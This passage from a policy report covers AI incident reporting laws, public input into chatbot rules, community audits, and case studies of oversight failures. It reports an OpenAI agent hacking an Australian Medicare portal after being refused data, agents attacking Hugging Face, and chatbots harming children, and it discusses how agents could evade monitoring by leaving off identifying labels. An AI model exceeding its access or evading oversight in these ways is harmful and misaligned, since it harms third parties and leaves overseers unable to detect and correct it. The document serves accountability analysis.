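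A provider has reason to limit its promise, since a thief could describe a break-in as research. Agreed rules of conduct would help tell researchers from thieves. The rules might require a researcher to stop once the flaw is clear, leave other people's data alone and give the provider time to respond before publishing.

### Incidents that companies must report to governments

Some laws require companies to report certain failures. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of the largest models. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and decisions about public benefits.

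| | SB 53 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Providers of high-risk systems |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| What | "Critical safety incidents" | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
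| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |

In the 24-hour case, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act, lists four kinds:

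- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

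Because of late changes to the bill, these definitions don't require a company whose weights are stolen to report the theft until somebody gets hurt. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. In November, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let officials order the immediate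 shutdown of a model in an emergency, but these are not yet law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also urges California to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. California's decision on these changes also matters elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

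Even a stronger SB 53 might leave out most of the harm that users report. The bromide poisoning injured one man, far short of the law's threshold of 50 people, and did not involve a loss of control over ChatGPT. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably fall outside the law for the same reasons. If a chatbot gave 1,000 people the same dangerous advice on different days, their injuries would be hard to count toward the threshold as a single incident.

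Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious harm to even one person, but only from high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not normally one. The council's chatbot might count as high-risk if the council used it to assess who qualifies for help with rent. Even then, the wrong answer it gave the tenant would have to breach her fundamental rights or seriously harm her. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the act's main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so Article 73 has little practical effect yet.

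Article 55 of the act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The bromide case might have qualified if it had happened in Europe. But OpenAI would have needed to hear about it and accept that ChatGPT's answer led to the poisoning, and the doctors had no record of that answer.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will produce an anonymized annual summary, so a person who reports an incident may never learn what came of it.

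High thresholds limit the number of cases an emergency office has to investigate. The rate that Sharma and colleagues found implies that tens of thousands of conversations a day on a large service might feed a user's delusions, and no such office could investigate them all. For less severe harms, a regulator could instead require regular totals and examine a sample, which would reveal a rise without officials having to review every case.

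### Letting the public write the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's study, conducted with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
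|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 adults in the United States, representative by age, gender, income and region | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States |
| Who was left out | People unfamiliar with generative AI | People who couldn't read English |
| What participants did | Proposed principles and voted on them | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices |
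| How disagreement was settled | A formula based on the votes | Internal review at OpenAI |

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model with a written list of principles called a constitution. The model chooses the possible answer to a request that better fits a principle, and training makes such answers more likely. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing constitution, partly from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

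The participants in the public version cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't fulfil, such as that the AI should report crimes. This left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

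Statements had to score at least about 0.723 to enter the constitution. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 90% of A and 50% of B support a statement. About 77% of all participants agree with it, but its score is 0.45, so it fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, since neither group can impose a principle that the other mostly rejects. But it protects only groups the software has identified. If disabled people make up 5% of each group, a principle that harms them still scores 0.90 and passes easily when everyone else votes for it.

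Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons.

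These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable, though the researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed the public's principles. The trained model was an experiment, and the documented effect on a product is much smaller. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, the company added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

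Participants agreed with each other more than one might expect, probably partly because many statements were as general as "AI should be respectful". People who agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind may disagree about what it should say to someone who shares a bad poem. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

OpenAI asked participants to judge particular answers, which reveals disagreements. It also had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI warns that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so the 80% may partly reflect that training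 rather than the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Participants supplied and judged the evidence, but OpenAI set the standard, and its reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers sometimes had reason to overrule participants. For example, a person may like a persuasive political answer when seeing only that answer, but the company has to consider what would happen if someone used its chatbot to persuade millions. However, OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it concedes that the process may not be legitimate enough.

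OpenAI adopted the changes in its Model Spec, which describes how its models are meant to behave. Someone would have to test ChatGPT before and after those changes to find out whether its answers changed. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

### Audits that communities lead

Ordinary people can also examine systems that a government or company uses on them. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) seems to weaken doubts about whether they are competent to do so. In the study, 110 people assessed 13 systems that help governments make decisions. Participants' risk ratings matched experts' severity ratings, and they applied their values consistently while taking account of each case. But they often recognised bias without making it a priority for the system's design.

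The participants read descriptions of the systems but didn't test them, so the study is evidence of their judgement rather than their skill at finding hidden faults. The researchers introduced the task using Eric, an invented social worker who cares about housing and jobs, which may have influenced what participants looked for. The exercise didn't lead to changes in any public system.

*Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, proposes audits designed from the start to bring about change. People affected by a system help choose it for audit, plan the investigation and collect the data, while professional auditors supply the technical skill. The people affected may never use the system. For instance, a recruiter operates a program that screens job applications, but its mistakes harm applicants.

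The method doesn't need the company's cooperation. If auditors can't see a system's code, applicants can donate their results, or the auditors can submit invented applications that differ only in a name or address. Community members may already know a system's quirks and can introduce the auditors to people who wouldn't trust a stranger. In 2022, Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence, on an outside audit of VioGén. Spanish police use this program to estimate a woman's risk of further attacks.

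This approach is slow, and the lack of internal data limits what the auditors can prove. Eticas is also describing its own method, so its claims about the benefits need outside confirmation. But its audits address power more directly than either company's survey did. The Eticas Foundation expects audit findings to support campaigns, proposals for new rules and, where necessary, lawsuits. A community can use a well-documented audit as evidence in court, and a court, unlike the community, can order a company to change its software.

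## What the three checks catch together

Users may report a fault that an auditor overlooks, and a watermark may show that a text is AI-written even if nobody complains about it. Three imperfect checks can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail for different reasons.

### How shared weaknesses add up

Suppose an audit, a system for tracing text and user reports each catch 60% of faults. If their misses are independent, 6.4% of faults (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all three.

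Now suppose that all three need information from the provider, such as its logs, and that the provider withholds this information for 20% of faults. When the information is available, each check catches 75%. Each check still catches 60% overall, because 75% of 80% is 60%. But all of them miss the faults for which the provider withholds information, as well as some of the rest:

share missed by every check = w + (1 − w)(1 − c)ᵏ

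Here w is the share of faults for which the provider withholds information, c is the share that each check catches when it has the information, and k is the number of checks. Together the checks miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 21% of faults, more than three times as many as before.

| Arrangement | Faults missed by every check |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 6.4% |
| Three checks, information withheld for 20% of faults | 21.3% |
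| Four checks, information withheld for 20% of faults | 20.3% |
| Three checks, information withheld for 10% of faults | 11.4% |

Adding a fourth check hardly helps, and even a hundred checks would miss 20% of the faults. If the provider withheld half as much, the checks would miss nearly half as many. Measuring each check separately would not reveal the shared weakness, because each catches 60% of the faults with or without it. Revealing it would require planting known faults and recording which checks found each one.

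The 21% estimate is still optimistic, because it assumes every check could in principle catch every fault. A watermark test, for example, can't detect a wrong dose of medicine. If only two independent checks can detect a certain kind of fault, together they miss 16% of those faults, and if only one can, it misses 40%.

False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly flags 5% of sound cases and the mistakes are independent, 14% of sound cases will get at least one flag. Acting only when at least two checks agree cuts this to 0.7%, but even three independent checks then miss 35% of real faults. It makes sense to investigate after one flag and to wait for more evidence before punishing anyone.

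### What the checks have in common

All three checks often depend on the provider's logs. An auditor samples them, an investigator searches them for a disputed text, and a provider uses them to confirm a user's complaint. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a case where logs were missing. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. But it could not say whether its customers had used its models on those systems, and cited its "zero data retention" policy. Such a policy protects customers' privacy, but it also leaves no record for outside checks to examine.

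Outsiders depend on the provider for both watermark keys and access to the model. If the provider refuses to let them use its watermark detector, they can't confirm that its model wrote a text. If it also withdraws the model, they can't reproduce what a user reported.

The number of faults that get repaired also depends on the provider's willingness to act. If three independent checks catch 93.6% of faults and the provider repairs only half of the faults it learns about, about 47% of all faults are repaired.

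One company often controls the logs, the detection keys, access to the model and the repairs. Giving some of that control to others makes the three checks less likely to fail together. For instance, users could keep their own transcripts, and a regulator could be able to order repairs.

### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to covert propaganda, one from Russia and one from Iran. Nearly everything known about how the groups used ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, because outsiders can't read the conversations.

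The Russian operators appear to have run a research centre in Latin America through an invented person called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees wrote much of what the centre published and apparently didn't know who they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), though, they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. The Iranian operators used it to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025.

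An editor who ran one of the Iranian articles through a good detector might have seen it flagged as AI-written 15 months before OpenAI's announcement. The flag would have been weak evidence, since an honest journalist writing in a second language might also polish an article with ChatGPT, and it would not have linked the article to Iran. A watermark test would probably not have helped, because OpenAI still listed no watermark for text in August 2026. A detector could have done harm in the case of the Russian centre, because people had written much of its research and a correct verdict of "human" would have made the centre look more genuine.

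An auditor who tested ChatGPT would have struggled to define the fault, because polishing an article is a legitimate use. Examining how well OpenAI finds such accounts would have been more productive. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. With samples of the logs, an auditor could have warned OpenAI's board before October that people were evading the restriction, but probably couldn't have identified them.

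The users had no reason to report themselves, but the people they deceived could have reported the deception. The users claimed to have emailed schools in Peru while posing as education officials in Lima, telling the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist. A head teacher who called the education office could have exposed the email as fake the same day, without knowing that AI was involved. Fact-checkers and officials refuted some of the campaign's other claims.

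OpenAI confirmed that stories matching the Peruvian operation appeared in the press. The evidence that schools held the events comes from the operators' own reports, and OpenAI warns that the operators took credit in those reports for things they had nothing to do with.

*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation* (Lautman, 2026) reports that in July, outside investigators at the group INPACT discovered invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, was paying for ChatGPT and Claude. An invoice proves that someone paid, but only the provider can look up the account and see what that person asked. INPACT did not establish whether these accounts belonged to the campaign that OpenAI later exposed, and OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind that campaign.

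### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released to parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it hacked the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

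Services Australia, which runs Medicare, later confirmed that the portal had a security flaw. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records, based on its own review.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company found it while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

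No user could have reported the breach, because the agent was working inside OpenAI. The target hadn't noticed the breach either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) describes a hearing at which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The agent also published no text for a detector to examine. It sent commands to a server, and commands are usually too short and predictable to carry a watermark.

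An audit had the best chance of helping, if it covered models used only by staff. Before June, an auditor could have asked whether agents under test could reach real websites and whether anyone was watching them. The answers would have gone to OpenAI's board, and perhaps to a regulator, in time to prevent the breach.

Finding the breach afterwards would have been much harder for an outsider. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If 1,000 runs in every billion involved a break-in, an auditor who read 3,000 runs at random would have a 0.3% chance of seeing one. OpenAI used its own models to search the runs, which cost more than $500,000 a day, about as much as an entire audit at the lowest assurance level. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

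The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack would not have found the Medicare breach either, because the official period of their investigation began a week after the breach.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the case in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That commits it to considering a reporting rule, but not to adopting one. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome such a rule.

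A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have brought OpenAI's email forward by two weeks. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, so a reporting rule also needs to require developers to look for incidents.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to one. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the product was defective, drew him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship, and responded badly when he wrote about suicide. In September 2025, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had died in November 2023, filed a suit with similar allegations.

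In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that most of Garcia's claims were legally sufficient to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. Character.AI and Google, both defendants, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so her case never reached a trial on whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

A report button would probably not have helped these children. A child attached to a chatbot has little reason to complain about it, and parents may not know about the conversations. The lawsuits came eight months after Sewell's death and 22 months after Juliana's.

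Outsiders could have tested the service much earlier, because they needed only an ordinary account. In 2025, two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults spend 50 hours on Character.AI using accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 interactions they judged harmful, about one every five minutes. The testers were looking for harm, so this is not the rate an ordinary child would encounter. But a similar test in 2023 could have warned the company, parents and regulators that such conversations were easy to have.

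The dispute was partly about who had written particular messages. Tracing the conversations to Character.AI would have added little, because nobody seriously disputed that they took place there. Users can edit a character's replies, and the company told reporters that Sewell had rewritten some to make them explicit. Most such messages are too short for a reliable watermark, but a signed record of the model's original words could have settled the question for his family and the court. Garcia told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company called them confidential trade secrets.

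Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025, two years after Juliana's death.

### How one check can direct another

The checks are more useful when people use the result of one to decide where to apply the next. For example, a parent might give an auditor a transcript in which a companion chatbot ignores a child's mention of suicide. The auditor could then write 200 test conversations that develop similarly and run them from a child's account. If the chatbot failed in 20 of them, its estimated failure rate on such conversations would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%.

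The provider's logs show that children raise the subject in 50,000 conversations a month. If the tests resemble those conversations, the chatbot fails in about 5,000 of them, and the true number is probably between 3,000 and 7,500. The parent knew about one failure and the auditor knew only the test results, but combined with the logs, their evidence shows roughly how often children get a bad answer. After the company fixes the fault, the auditor can run 300 new tests. If the chatbot passes them all, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1%, or fewer than 500 conversations a month.

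Researchers can also use an audit to decide which user reports to look for. If the chatbot fails mostly after 50 messages in the audit, they can ask volunteers to donate long conversations.

Tracing is most useful when a text circulates with no record of how it was made. Suppose a leaflet tells parents to give too much of a children's medicine, and a test finds one provider's watermark in it. An investigator then knows which model to test and which company to ask for logs. Testing the model could show whether it gives the wrong dose to anyone who asks or only to someone who instructs it to. The watermark can't show this because it is evidence only of where the text came from.

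Following up leads in this way makes the checks less independent. If auditors test only what users report, they will miss the harms that users don't notice, and their audits will not correct for the bias in who reports. An investigator who has seen a detector's flag may also read an ambiguous log as confirmation. Auditors can limit both problems by reserving part of their budget for tests that aren't based on user reports, and by having someone who hasn't seen the flag read the log.

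A lead is also useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The email about Medicare went to the right agency, but the review found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks, not for recognising a novel incident like this one. It recommends better information sharing between the technical agencies and the officials who coordinate the response. Most reports about chatbots must pass between more parties, including users, companies, auditors and regulators, and usually none of them has a duty to pass a report on.

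### Where the chain breaks

OpenAI was able to expose the Russian and Iranian operators because they used a service it runs. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider would have had an account to ban or a log to search. Investigators would have had only the published articles and the false names. OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence campaigns in two and a half years, but nobody can make a similar count for campaigns that use downloaded models, and banning an account may even push its owner to switch to a downloaded model.

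Auditors can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than most others because anyone can inspect the weights, but a fault they find will remain in every copy already downloaded. Someone harmed by a modified copy may not know whom to report it to.

Private conversations pose a different problem, because the provider could act but may have no record of what happened. The provider could sign each conversation and give the user the only copy, which would avoid the privacy risks of logging every conversation. Users could then prove what the chatbot wrote if they were harmed, or delete their copy if they wanted privacy. This would not help if the user had died and the family couldn't open the device.

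Agents are hard to oversee because the evidence of what they did is in two places. Services Australia's server could have recorded strange requests without identifying the company behind them. OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions, but it was one among billions. A provider could make the two records easier to match by attaching a signed label to every request its agents send, so that a server's owner would know whom to contact. The provider would have to add the label outside the agent's control, because an agent trying to get into a system might leave it off. Even with labels, the server's owner would still have to notice that something was wrong, and requests from an agent running on downloaded weights would probably carry no label.
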